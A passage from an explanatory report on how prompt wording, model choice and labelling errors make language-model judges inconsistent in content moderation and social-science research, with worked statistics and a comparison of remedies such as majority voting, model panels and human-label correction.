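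Llama Guard 4, a model built for safety judgments, was harder to adapt. Using its own categories, it flagged 15 per cent of a sample of posts from news organisations, universities and similar accounts, though people considered none of the posts unsafe. With Bluesky's policy, it flagged 4 per cent. But on random posts it was still less accurate than Llama 4 Scout, the general model from which Meta built it.

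*Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) reports a test at eBay on moderating hate speech and medical misinformation. Two small, older models first decided which items to remove without any rules, then decided again under a looser or a stricter policy. They reversed between 10 and 80 per cent of the decisions that the researchers expected the policy to overturn. The lowest figure was for Llama 3.1 8B, which under the stricter policy removed only 10 per cent of the medical claims it had first allowed.

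These figures understate how well the models followed the policies. If a model had first allowed an item, Barreto and colleagues counted that item as a conflict with the stricter policy, but a stricter policy also allows harmless items. After further training on the stricter hate speech policy, Llama removed 75 per cent of the hateful posts it had first allowed, 79 per cent of the offensive ones, and 5 per cent of those that were neither. The researchers treat the low rate for the last group as resistance to the policy, though leaving those posts up was probably correct.

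Reclaimed slurs are a harder case, because the same word can express pride or contempt. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems, also mostly older ones, on 300 posts labelled by members of the affected communities. No system reliably agreed with those labels. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

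### One million posts a day

A small flip rate affects many people on a large platform. Suppose a platform checks one million posts a day and rewords its prompt without meaning to change the policy. If 2 per cent of the verdicts flip, the new wording changes 20,000 decisions a day.

The effect on removals can be much larger than 2 per cent. Suppose the platform removes 30,000 posts a day under either prompt, but switching prompts leaves up 10,000 of those posts and removes 10,000 others instead. A third of the removals are different, but someone who monitors only the daily total won't see the change.

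Some of these decisions would have changed even with the old prompt. If rerunning it flips 0.5 per cent of verdicts, noise accounts for about 5,000 of the 20,000 changes. The 2 per cent flip rate is also an assumption and may be too high for ordinary traffic, which probably has fewer borderline posts than most test sets. But many platforms handle more than a million posts. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion from Bluesky between March and December 2025, or about 3.7 million a day. At that volume, a 2 per cent flip rate would change about 75,000 decisions a day.

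Prompt wording could also affect platforms' own statistics. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company will use AI to help measure how common violating content is. If a language model does this, a new prompt could make violations appear to rise or fall when users' behaviour has not changed, just as the share of DeepSeek's answers judged harmful changed while the answers stayed the same.

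### Consistency and appeals

Meta (2026) says that AI helps it apply human judgment "more consistently across billions of pieces of content". This is plausible in the sense that two identical posts will nearly always get the same verdict if the same model judges them with the same prompt. Thousands of human moderators could not guarantee that. The same line between permitted and forbidden posts then applies to everyone, though its position may depend partly on arbitrary choices of wording.

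Changing the prompt ends that equality. Suppose the newspaper's judge allows "Somebody should teach that councillor a lesson" on Monday. The editor then tidies up the prompt, and on Tuesday the judge removes the same sentence from another reader's comment. The published rule against threats has not changed, so the second reader has a fair complaint. To answer it, the editor would need to know which version of the prompt produced each verdict. Testing two definitions on live comments creates the same problem within a day.

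An appeal helps only if it adds something the original decision lacked. A consistent judge that sees the same comment and prompt again will repeat its verdict, right or wrong. If an inconsistent judge removes a borderline comment in 70 per cent of runs, each appeal has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding by luck, and a reader who can appeal three times has a 66 per cent chance of winning at least once. A different prompt would catch some verdicts that depend on wording, but not those that come from what the model learned in training. The reader needs a person or a differently trained model to catch those.

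*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that people who lost Facebook or Instagram accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* states that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. Both statements may be accurate if many appeals never reach that stage.

Moderation errors have also affected politics. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) describes restrictions this autumn on the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. These cases aren't evidence that a prompt's wording contributed, but they show why appeals need to be quick, since a campaign gains little from getting its page back after the election.

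Meta says its newer moderation systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 per cent more violations, according to a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). Employees told the Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. A lower average error rate is compatible with these complaints, because the remaining mistakes could be concentrated in particular languages and kinds of speech. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces research towards industry guidance on using language models while protecting free expression.

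## What happens to research findings based on machine labels?

Unlike moderators, who act on single verdicts, researchers usually count them. Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether the newspaper gets more toxic comments from supporters of the opposition than from supporters of the government. A judge labels 200 comments from each group, and the researcher compares the shares marked toxic. A statistical test then gives a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups were really the same. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

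Let $t$ be the true share of toxic comments in a group, $m$ the share of toxic comments that the judge misses, and $f$ the share of harmless comments that it flags. On average, the judge will mark this share of the group as toxic:

$$\hat t = t(1 - m) + (1 - t)f.$$

If $m$ and $f$ are the same for groups $A$ and $B$, the measured difference is

$$\hat t_A - \hat t_B = (t_A - t_B)(1 - m - f).$$

Errors that are equally common in both groups make a real difference look smaller, but they don't create a false one. Suppose 30 per cent of the opposition comments and 20 per cent of the government comments are toxic, and the judge mislabels 15 per cent of comments, whatever their correct label or group. It will mark about 36 and 29 per cent as toxic, respectively. With correct labels the p-value would be about 0.02, but with the judge's labels it is about 0.13, so the researcher misses a real difference.

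Suppose instead that 20 per cent of the comments are toxic in both groups. A second judge misses 10 per cent of the toxic comments in each group, but it flags 5 per cent of the harmless government comments and 20 per cent of the harmless opposition ones, perhaps because opposition supporters swear more. It therefore marks 22 per cent of government comments and 34 per cent of opposition comments as toxic. The p-value is below 0.01, and the researcher reports a difference that doesn't exist, even though this judge labels 88 per cent of the comments correctly, compared with 85 per cent for the first.

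Labelling more comments would fix the first study, but in the second it would only make the false difference look more certain. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompt and model, and that they become more misleading as a study's data grows.

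A model's error rate can easily differ between groups. If a model has the dialect bias that Törnberg found, for example, a study that uses it to compare two online communities could mistake a difference in dialect for a difference in toxicity.

### Accurate labels, wrong effects

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a drug trial in which an annotator reads 10,000 patients' notes for signs of a side effect. The drug multiplies the odds of the side effect by 2.7. An annotator that got a random 15 per cent of the labels wrong produced an estimate of 1.9. Two others were about 94 per cent accurate, but their errors depended on whether the patient took the drug. One missed a quarter of the side effects among patients who took the drug and almost none among the rest, which cut the estimate to 1.4. The other missed far more in the comparison group, which raised the estimate to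 4.2.

Different models can also err in different directions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a study of small models, gives two examples. A lenient model makes a website look safer than it is, while a model that prefers neutral labels makes public opinion look less polarised. It warns that researchers who switch models mid-project could reverse their finding without changing the analysis.

### Testing 2,361 hypotheses

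In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often labelling errors change a conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as detecting humour or deciding whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left- or right-wing. Eighteen models, from tiny ones up to GPT-4o, labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

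For each task, the researchers split the texts into two groups, either by a known fact such as the author's sex or by whether they contained a keyword such as "Trump". They tested whether a label was more common in one group, which gave 2,361 hypotheses in total. They ran each test with human labels and again with the labels from every combination of model and prompt, and treated the result from the human labels as correct.

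The study distinguishes four errors. In a *Type I error*, the model's labels show a significant difference where the human labels show none. In a *Type II error*, the model's labels show no significant difference where the human labels show one. A *Type S error* (for "sign") is a significant difference in the wrong direction. A *Type M error* (for "magnitude") is a significant difference in the right direction but of the wrong size.

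The overall risk is the sum of the Type I, Type II and Type S error rates, divided by two. The Type I rate comes from hypotheses without a real difference, and the other two rates come from hypotheses with one. Errors of size are not included. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Labels from | Type I | Type II | Type S | Overall risk | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 | 40.5 |
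| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 31.6 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 | 77.1 |
| Random choice | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 | – |

The strongest models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time and the smallest about half the time. These rates are not the share of published findings that are wrong, because the measure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. A method that never found any difference would have an error rate of exactly 50 per cent, so the smallest models were hardly more useful than random labels.

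The risk of a wrong conclusion varied between tasks, from 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent for some models on ideology and factual accuracy. Accurate labels could still carry a high risk. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Even when GPT-4o's labels revealed a real difference, their estimate of its size was within 10 per cent of the true value in only 2.7 per cent of cases.

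Baumann and colleagues also report that the risk was unrelated to how well human annotators agreed. Their evidence for this is weak because they had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed. Agreement was therefore perfect on many of the tasks, which left little variation to compare.

Removing those texts probably made the models look better too, since models' labels are often least stable on disputed texts. Other features of the study may have made them look worse. For example, if human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and a model's labels give 0.06, the study counts the model's result as a wrong conclusion, although the two results are nearly the same. Baumann and colleagues checked whether uncertainty in the human results affected the risk of wrong conclusions and found the risk largely stable. That check doesn't show whether the human labels were right.

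The other main limitation is that the researchers tested only models from 2025 or earlier and capped each answer at 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Newer models may do better, though the gains from size were already shrinking. Moving from the 1-billion-parameter Llama to the 8-billion one cut the risk by almost 14 points, but moving from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by only 5 more.

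### Choosing the model and prompt to fit the result

The 31 per cent risk applies to a researcher who picks a reasonable prompt without knowing what result it will give. Baumann and colleagues also examined what a dishonest researcher could do by trying every combination and reporting only the most convenient one. For 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a significant result. The researcher could also hide 98.1 per cent of the real differences and reverse 68.3 per cent of them.

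The paper's abstract attributes this to "just a handful of prompt paraphrases", but the figures also depend on a free choice among 18 models, some of them very poor. With five to seven prompts, there are at least 90 combinations of model and prompt per task. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 99 per cent.

Even with only the seven best models, at least one combination produced a false positive for 69.7 per cent of the hypotheses without a real difference. Each of these models had a false positive rate of 26 to 30 per cent, so if their errors had been independent, 35 or more combinations would have produced at least one false positive for almost every such hypothesis. But about 30 per cent of these hypotheses had none. The false positives must have clustered on the same hypotheses, so repeating an analysis with a second good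 model may repeat the mistake.

Ordinary *p-hacking* means trying different analyses of the same data until one is significant. With machine labels, a researcher can instead change the data by rewording the prompt, and a reader who sees only the final prompt can't tell. In principle, someone could do the same with human coders, but rehiring them for every new set of instructions would be slow and expensive. This can happen without bad intent, because a researcher who adjusts a prompt until the results look sensible is also selecting among results.

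Many researchers would be unable to tell if errors in machine labels had distorted their findings. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers that tested models as annotators or gave advice on using them. Of the 85 that recommended using the models, 48 did not address validation.

### Why prompts explain so little on average

Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt design accounts for less than 1 per cent of the explained variation in risk. This is compatible with their finding that someone free to choose the prompt and model can get almost any result, because the two findings are about different things.

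The small figure comes from a regression that predicts whether a conclusion will be wrong. The only features of the prompt it includes are whether the prompt contains worked examples and whether it is detailed or brief. It doesn't include which paraphrase the researcher used. The whole regression explains only 15.4 per cent of the variation, and most of any effect of paraphrasing is in the part it doesn't explain.

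Even a regression that included every paraphrase could miss the effect, because it measures whether prompts are better or worse on average. Suppose two prompts each lead to a wrong conclusion on 30 of 100 hypotheses, but not the same 30. The risk of a wrong conclusion is 30 per cent with either prompt, so knowing which one a researcher used doesn't help predict that risk. But a researcher who chose the prompt separately for each hypothesis could reach up to 60 wrong conclusions.

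Experiments on political texts show the same pattern. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on four tasks. Giving the model a persona or asking it to reason step by step sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and the variation between tasks was routinely larger than the average effect of either technique.

A conclusion is especially easy to change when the result is close to the significance threshold. Suppose the political scientist's judge marks 60 of the 200 opposition comments and 42 of the 200 government comments as toxic, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. If a rewording adds just two toxic labels to the government group, the p-value rises to about 0.07 and the difference is no longer significant at the 0.05 level. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the rate of false positives approached 70 per cent for hypotheses whose p-value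 with human labels was just above 0.05.

Borderline results can't explain everything, however. Reversing a significant difference between two groups of 200 comments might require moving it from 9 points in one direction to 9 in the other. A few scattered label changes aren't enough to do that. The changes have to differ between the two groups, as they did when the second judge labeled the opposition's swearing. Baumann and colleagues also found substantial error rates when p-values were far from 0.05.

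### Do labelling errors rarely matter?

Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, are much less worried. They argue that mislabelling "is rarely going to overturn conclusions" because it mostly shrinks estimated effects, and that researchers often don't need the best model available.

Bisbee and Spirling analyse labels that serve as the explanation in a study, not the outcome. For example, a researcher might use a model's guess of a politician's party to explain how often the politician tweets about Covid. In the simplest case, half of the items have the label, and labelling errors are unrelated to the true label, the outcome and everything else in the analysis. Under these assumptions, errors pull the estimated effect towards zero. Their simulations suggest that moderate departures from the assumptions do only moderate damage.

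Bisbee and Spirling tested this on a study that identified politicians' parties from their tweets in 11 countries. Fourteen versions of OpenAI's models had similar error rates. A second study, on offensive posts, fits their assumptions less well. Three GPT models mislabelled about 15 per cent of the inoffensive posts but 34 to 42 per cent of the offensive ones. Bisbee and Spirling acknowledge that errors like these can make a statistical correction fail or exaggerate the effect, and that researchers need a reliable sample of labels to tell whether this has happened.

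Baumann and colleagues' results partly support this view. For their strongest models, the most common wrong conclusion was a missed difference, as expected if effects shrink. But shrinkage can't explain why GPT-4o's labels gave false positives 26 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for random labels. Some of these false positives were probably borderline cases. Baumann and colleagues also corrupted the human labels at random until they were only as accurate as a model's. On several tasks, some models' labels led to more wrong conclusions than the corrupted labels did, so those models' errors were probably related to the groups being compared.

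### Published studies with new labels

Re-analyses of published studies from 2026 show both outcomes. Yang and Wang replaced the human annotators in two studies with eight models, keeping the data and analysis the same.

The first was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils in American primary schools. Human raters had scored the pupils' essays, and by their scores the programme's effect on writing about social studies was 0.44. With the models' scores, the effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 and was always positive and significant. A school using those scores would still have concluded that the programme worked, but might have reached a different decision about whether it was worth the money. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones, gpt-oss-120B, didn't produce the effect closest to the original.

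In the second study, crowd workers had labelled Russian state television news items by whom each report credited or blamed. Their labels associated officials more strongly with good economic news than with bad, by about 24 percentage points. Some models reproduced this result, but Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave the opposite one. Gemma and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on half of the items, which suggests that they interpreted the task differently.

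A better model may not fix that kind of disagreement. Simulations in *What is a protest anyway?* show that a poorly defined category biases the final result, and that neither a more accurate model nor a later statistical correction can remove this bias on its own.

Stronger models have not removed the problem in economics either. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three frontier models the same rubric for rating how exposed jobs are to language models. The average rating from one model was 3.6 times that from another. In an analysis of individual workers, the estimated effect varied by a factor of 2.4 depending on which model supplied the ratings. In an analysis of counties, it varied from significantly negative to positive but not significant. That positive estimate is compatible with no effect or even a small negative one, so the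 county results differ less than their signs suggest.

The largest re-analysis may be one that applied 15 models to 14 political science studies. According to third-party notes titled *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, the models' labels changed the sign or significance of the original result in 37 per cent of cases. That is close to Baumann and colleagues' 31 per cent, but the notes have too little detail for a proper comparison.

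These re-analyses swapped models instead of rewording prompts, so they don't show how much wording alone would have changed the published results. But a researcher who labels texts with one model and one prompt faces both risks, and can't tell from the labels whether the errors are related to the groups. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, conclude that researchers need a validation sample to model the errors, and advise anyone who can't get one against using the labels.

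## What makes verdicts more stable, and at what cost?

Repeating a judgment and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation but not bias. If a judge removes the comment about the councillor in three runs out of ten, a single run will leave it up 70 per cent of the time, and the majority of nine runs will leave it up about 90 per cent of the time. But if a judge tends to mark harmless comments in African American English as toxic, most of the nine runs will contain the same mistake. Some remedies reduce neither random variation nor bias, and only show how uncertain the verdicts are.

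| Remedy | Effect on random variation | Effect on bias | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Reduces it | None | Hides how close a decision was |
| Clearer rules | Reduces it on borderline texts | Reduces bias that comes from gaps in the rules | People's time |
| Hiding the source | Little | Removes the effect of the hidden cue | Loses information that some rules need |
| Opposite questions | Finds some unstable verdicts | Offsets a leaning towards "yes" or "no" | Two calls per item, plus review |
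| Several wordings | Reduces it | Reduces only what is peculiar to one wording | Two to five calls per item |
| Several models | Reduces it, but less than their number suggests | Reduces only biases they don't share | One call per model |
| Human labels with correction | Can increase it | Removes it from totals and comparisons | Labelling, and more missed effects |
| Ambiguity-aware bounds | Disclose doubt about unclear texts | None | Wide ranges |
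| Full reporting | Discloses it | Discloses part of it | Extra runs |

Lowering the temperature is the easiest of these measures. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, agreement between five identical runs had a kappa of 0.89 at a temperature near zero and 0.39 at 0.7. At the lower temperature, the borderline comment gets the same verdict nearly every time, though not necessarily a better one.

### Clearer rules

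*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tests a revised codebook on one of its 14 tasks. The task was to decide whether advice to American leaders during Cold War crises was mainly about an adversary's domestic politics and resolve or about military matters. The revised codebook had clearer definitions, more explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for texts that mix the two subjects.

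Under the new codebook, agreement among the three human coders rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also agreed more with the coders, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two weak models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder to apply. Crowd workers disagreed less among themselves, but their agreement with the coders rose by only 5.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

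The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the coders labelled the same 100 texts a second time and one of them had written the new rules. The models had no memory of the first round, but their agreement with the coders could rise simply because the coders' labels had become more consistent.

Agreement can also improve for bad reasons. If the newspaper counted a comment as a threat only when it contained the word "kill", every annotator would agree and most threats would stay up. The revised codebook passes one check for this problem. Coders using it disagreed with the original study's labels about as often as they disagreed with one another, so they were probably still applying the same concept.

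Nakamura and colleagues also used their 64 prompt versions to estimate which parts of a prompt bring models' judgments closer to people's. Classification rules added 3.1 percentage points of agreement, standard wording for the labels added 1.6, and a role for the model added 1.3. A definition and a request to reason step by step added about 0.6 each. These average effects are small, but their order suggests that an editor's time is better spent on rules than on personas.

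One recommended way to find the gaps in a codebook is to label a small random sample by hand, then run several models on more texts and read the ones on which they disagree, revising the rules until clearer wording no longer resolves any disagreements. The random sample is still necessary because the models can all make the same mistake, and reading only the disagreements would miss it.

### Hiding the source

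If the newspaper deletes the line "Written by Peter Lund, a member of the opposition party", that line can no longer affect the verdict, and deleting it adds no running cost. Telling the judge to ignore the line is less reliable. In Vallejo Vera and Driggers' experiment, party names still shifted the labels despite such an instruction.

Removing the author's identity is harder when the text itself gives clues to it. A statement that begins "We Greens" needs editing, and no simple edit removes a dialect. Hiding the author also loses information needed to apply some rules. If the newspaper's rule depends on intent, the editor could have the judge assess every comment without its author and look up the author only when the comment is ambiguous.

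Running items with and without the source shows whether the source affects the verdicts. Suppose the editor does this for 1,000 comments and 40 verdicts differ. If 15 verdicts differ when the editor runs the version without a name twice, then roughly 25 of the 40 changes come from the author line. Swapping one party's name for another is also a useful check. These comparisons measure the bias but don't remove it. They need two or three calls per comment, but a sample of comments is enough.

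### Asking the opposite question

Asking both "Is it toxic?" and "Is it non-toxic?" can offset a judge's leaning towards one answer. Let $s$ be the strength of the evidence that a comment is toxic, and $b$ the judge's leaning towards "yes". The judge's score for "yes" is $s + b$ on the first question and $-s + b$ on the second. Subtracting one from the other removes the leaning:

$$(s + b) - (-s + b) = 2s.$$

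This requires access to the judge's probabilities, and it works fully only if the leaning is equally strong on both questions. GPT-4's uneven preference for the label "B" in Brucks and Toubia's experiment suggests that the strength often differs.

With plain yes-or-no answers, the editor can accept a verdict when the two answers are consistent and send the comment to a person when they aren't. At the contradiction rates Hwang and colleagues found for toxicity, the editor would send about 21 of every 1,000 comments to a person with GPT-5 as the judge. With Qwen 2.5 14B, the number would be about 709, which is so many that a person might as well read them all. Hwang and colleagues used the paired answers to diagnose judges, which is weaker evidence for sending contradictions to a person than a test of whether doing so improves the final verdicts.

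The scoring program must also reverse the second answer before comparing it with the first, or it will record correct answers as flips, as happened in the withdrawn version of JudgeSense.

Asking a judge opposite questions can't reveal a bias in the evidence itself. If a writer's dialect raises $s$, the judge will answer "yes" to "toxic" and "no" to "non-toxic", and these consistent answers will both be wrong.

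### Several wordings

Taking the majority verdict across several wordings reduces the influence of any one of them, but five wordings cost five times as much as one. The researchers behind *Prompt Lottery* therefore developed a selective method:

1. They ran five wordings on a large collection of items and looked for a verdict that at least three of them shared.
2. They recorded whether the original wording had given that verdict.
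3. They trained DeBERTa, a small and cheap language model, on about 370,000 of these records to predict from the prompt and the item whether the original wording would match the majority.
4. For a new item, the judge uses only the original wording if DeBERTa predicts a match.
5. Otherwise the judge also uses the other wordings, and the majority decides.

The selective method recovered 86 per cent of the decisions that came from always using all five wordings, compared with 44 per cent for the original wording alone. It therefore achieved three quarters of the possible improvement, or 42 of 56 percentage points.

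The researchers put the cost at about twice that of a single prompt. On rating tasks, 38 per cent of items had a majority after three wordings, 21 per cent needed up to five, and 41 per cent never had one. Stopping as soon as three wordings agree therefore takes an average of

$$0.377 \times 3 + 0.623 \times 5 \approx 4.25 \text{ calls}.$$

They then assumed that DeBERTa lets 69.4 per cent of items through after one call, which gives $0.694 \times 1 + 0.306 \times 4.25 \approx 1.99$ calls. But 69.4 per cent is the share of *stable* items that DeBERTa recognises as stable. On the rating tasks, only 44 per cent of items were stable in this sense. DeBERTa also wrongly lets through about 15 per cent of the unstable ones, so the share that stops after one call should be

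$$0.44 \times 0.694 + 0.56 \times 0.149 \approx 0.39.$$

The average is then about 3.0 calls, so on ratings the method would use around 40 per cent fewer calls than running all five wordings, not 60 per cent fewer. Someone who starts from scratch also has to run all five wordings on the training items.

Agreement with the majority is useful only if the majority is better. The next table shows how strongly verdicts correlated with human ratings on the three datasets that had them.

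| Dataset | Original wording | Average of five | Majority only | Majority, or else average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

"Majority only" has the highest correlations, but it leaves out the items on which no three wordings agreed, which are probably the hardest. Among the methods that give every item a rating, the plain average did best on two of the three datasets. It beat the original wording on all three, by 0.05 to 0.12.

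Some of this gain might have come from asking five times rather than from varying the wording. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare their method with running one prompt repeatedly at a higher temperature, which would use the same amount of compute and need no paraphrases.

They advise against using several wordings for yes-or-no tasks, because the verdict from the original wording already matched the majority verdict across wordings about 95 per cent of the time. This advice is doubtful for moderation, where violations are rare and changing 5 per cent of the verdicts could change most of the removals.

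### Panels of models

Using several models instead of several wordings seems a better way to get independent opinions. How much it helps depends on whether the models make their mistakes on the same items. Suppose $n$ judges have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between the errors of any two is $r$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right].$$

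Independent judges would have an average with variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent judges when the correlation between them, $r$, is 0, and to only one when $r$ is 1. As the panel grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches $1/r$, so at a correlation of 0.4 no panel is equivalent to more than 2.5 independent judges.

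Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between the judges' errors averaged 0.391, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. When they picked the better of two chatbot answers in RewardBench, it was 0.44:

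$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.44} \approx 1.99.$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main test, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time.

The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of these items and its best member on 71.8 per cent. On the other three datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. This comparison favours the single judge, because Kohli needed the correct answers to identify it. Still, someone with a few hundred labelled items could make a good guess at which judge is best and pay for one model instead of nine.

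Obvious ways to make the panel more diverse did not work. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, including Claude and Gemini at 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the panel's value to 1.93. Rewording the prompt left it at 2.17, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges recovered very little of the accuracy lost to correlation.

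Part of the correlation comes from the difficulty of the items rather than from anything the models share. When an item confuses most annotators, their errors will coincide even if they never influence each other. Kohli estimated that ten people annotating the same items would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent annotators. The models therefore still do poorly compared with people, but the gap is smaller than "nine judges, two votes" suggests.

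The results for 32 judges showed that a larger panel doesn't solve the problem, but Li and colleagues found that choosing the members differently helps somewhat. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The panel's effective size, a measure of how varied its errors are, rose by 25 to 56 per cent, and its accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. A strong judge that repeats another's mistakes can help a panel less than a weaker one that makes different mistakes. Finding such replacements requires items with known answers.

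The formula also applies to verdicts from several wordings of one prompt, which come from the same model and so share its blind spots. If errors under five wordings had a correlation of 0.7, the five verdicts would be worth only 1.3 independent ones. A panel would not cancel the dialect bias that Törnberg found in 18 of 19 models either, because its members would mostly err in the same direction.

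### Human labels and statistical correction

A researcher who needs totals or comparisons doesn't have to fix every verdict. It can be enough to have people label a random sample and use it to estimate the judge's error. In the simplest version, the corrected share of toxic comments is

$$\hat t = \bar L_{\text{all}} + (\bar H_{\text{sample}} - \bar L_{\text{sample}}),$$

where $\bar L$ is the share that the judge marks as toxic and $\bar H$ the share that people mark. Suppose 20 per cent of the newspaper's comments are toxic, whichever side they come from, but the judge marks 34 per cent of those by opposition supporters because they swear more. In a typical random sample of 100, people mark 20 comments and the judge 34. The correction is −14 points, which brings the estimate back to 20 per cent.

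The estimate is now unbiased but much less precise, since the correction rests on 100 comments. If the judge misses 10 per cent of the toxic comments and flags 20 per cent of the harmless ones, the standard error is about 4.0 points, even with unlimited machine labels. The 100 human labels alone would give the same standard error, so the machine labels add no precision here. They help when the judge is more accurate. For government comments, where it flags only 5 per cent of the harmless ones, the standard error falls to 2.4 points.

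Comparing the groups combines both errors into one of about 4.7 points. With an error that large, the researcher would miss a real 10-point difference roughly four times in ten.

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 methods of using human labels. People labelled texts chosen at random, texts on which the model was least confident, or texts that another program predicted the model would get wrong. The researchers then used the human labels alone, put them in place of the matching machine labels, or combined the two with a statistical correction. Using human labels alone gave three methods, one for each way of choosing texts. The other two approaches gave nine each, because the researchers also varied the model: they picked one at random, always used GPT-4o, or used the one that performed best on the human sample.

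With 100 human labels and no machine labels, about 10 per cent of the hypotheses without a real difference gave a false positive. Replacing some machine labels with human ones, without correcting the results, left the rate at 30 to 38 per cent. A correction called *confidence-driven inference*, which gives machine labels less weight when they add noise, reached the intended 5 per cent with as few as 100 human labels. Another, *design-based supervised learning*, also cut false positives considerably. But the corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture.

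The low false positive rate for 100 human labels is weak evidence in their favor, because such a small sample rarely shows any effect, and even random labels had a similarly low rate. The study also gave human labels an advantage by treating them as the truth, when a real team would make some mistakes.

A larger human sample led to fewer errors of both kinds. With 1,000 human labels and no machine labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20 per cent, lower on average than for any method that used a model. With very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model could help. Choosing the model by its performance on the human sample reduced the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. How people chose the texts to label made little difference.

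A more accurate judge than these older models would make the corrections more worthwhile. Baumann and colleagues recommend human labels alone or confidence-driven inference for claims of a new discovery, and the uncorrected mixture where missing an effect would be worse than reporting a false one. Using the uncorrected mixture is risky, because a judge that treats the two groups differently can create an apparent effect by itself.

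### Bounds for texts without a clear label

Statistical correction assumes that every text has a correct label. For texts that a codebook leaves open, Nakamura and colleagues propose *ambiguity-aware bounds*. Let $A_i$ be 1 if text $i$ is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear, and let $Y_i$ be its label, 1 or 0. The share of texts in the category lies between

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1 - A_i)Y_i \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(1 - A_i)Y_i + A_i\right].$$

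The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as a 0, and the upper bound counts every one as a 1. Suppose that of 1,000 comments by opposition supporters, 150 are clearly toxic, 730 are clearly not, and 120 are ambiguous. The toxic share is then between 15 and 27 per cent. If the range for government supporters is 10 to 19 per cent, the opposition share could be anywhere from 4 points lower to 17 points higher, so the labels don't show which group's comments are more often toxic.

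A person can estimate the share of ambiguous comments without reading all 1,000. Several models label the comments, and their disagreement is a first guess at which are ambiguous. The person then checks a random sample. If the models' disagreement marks 9 per cent of all comments as ambiguous, and it marks 9 in a sample of 100 but the person finds 12, the estimate rises from 9 to 12 per cent. This is the same correction as for the toxic share.

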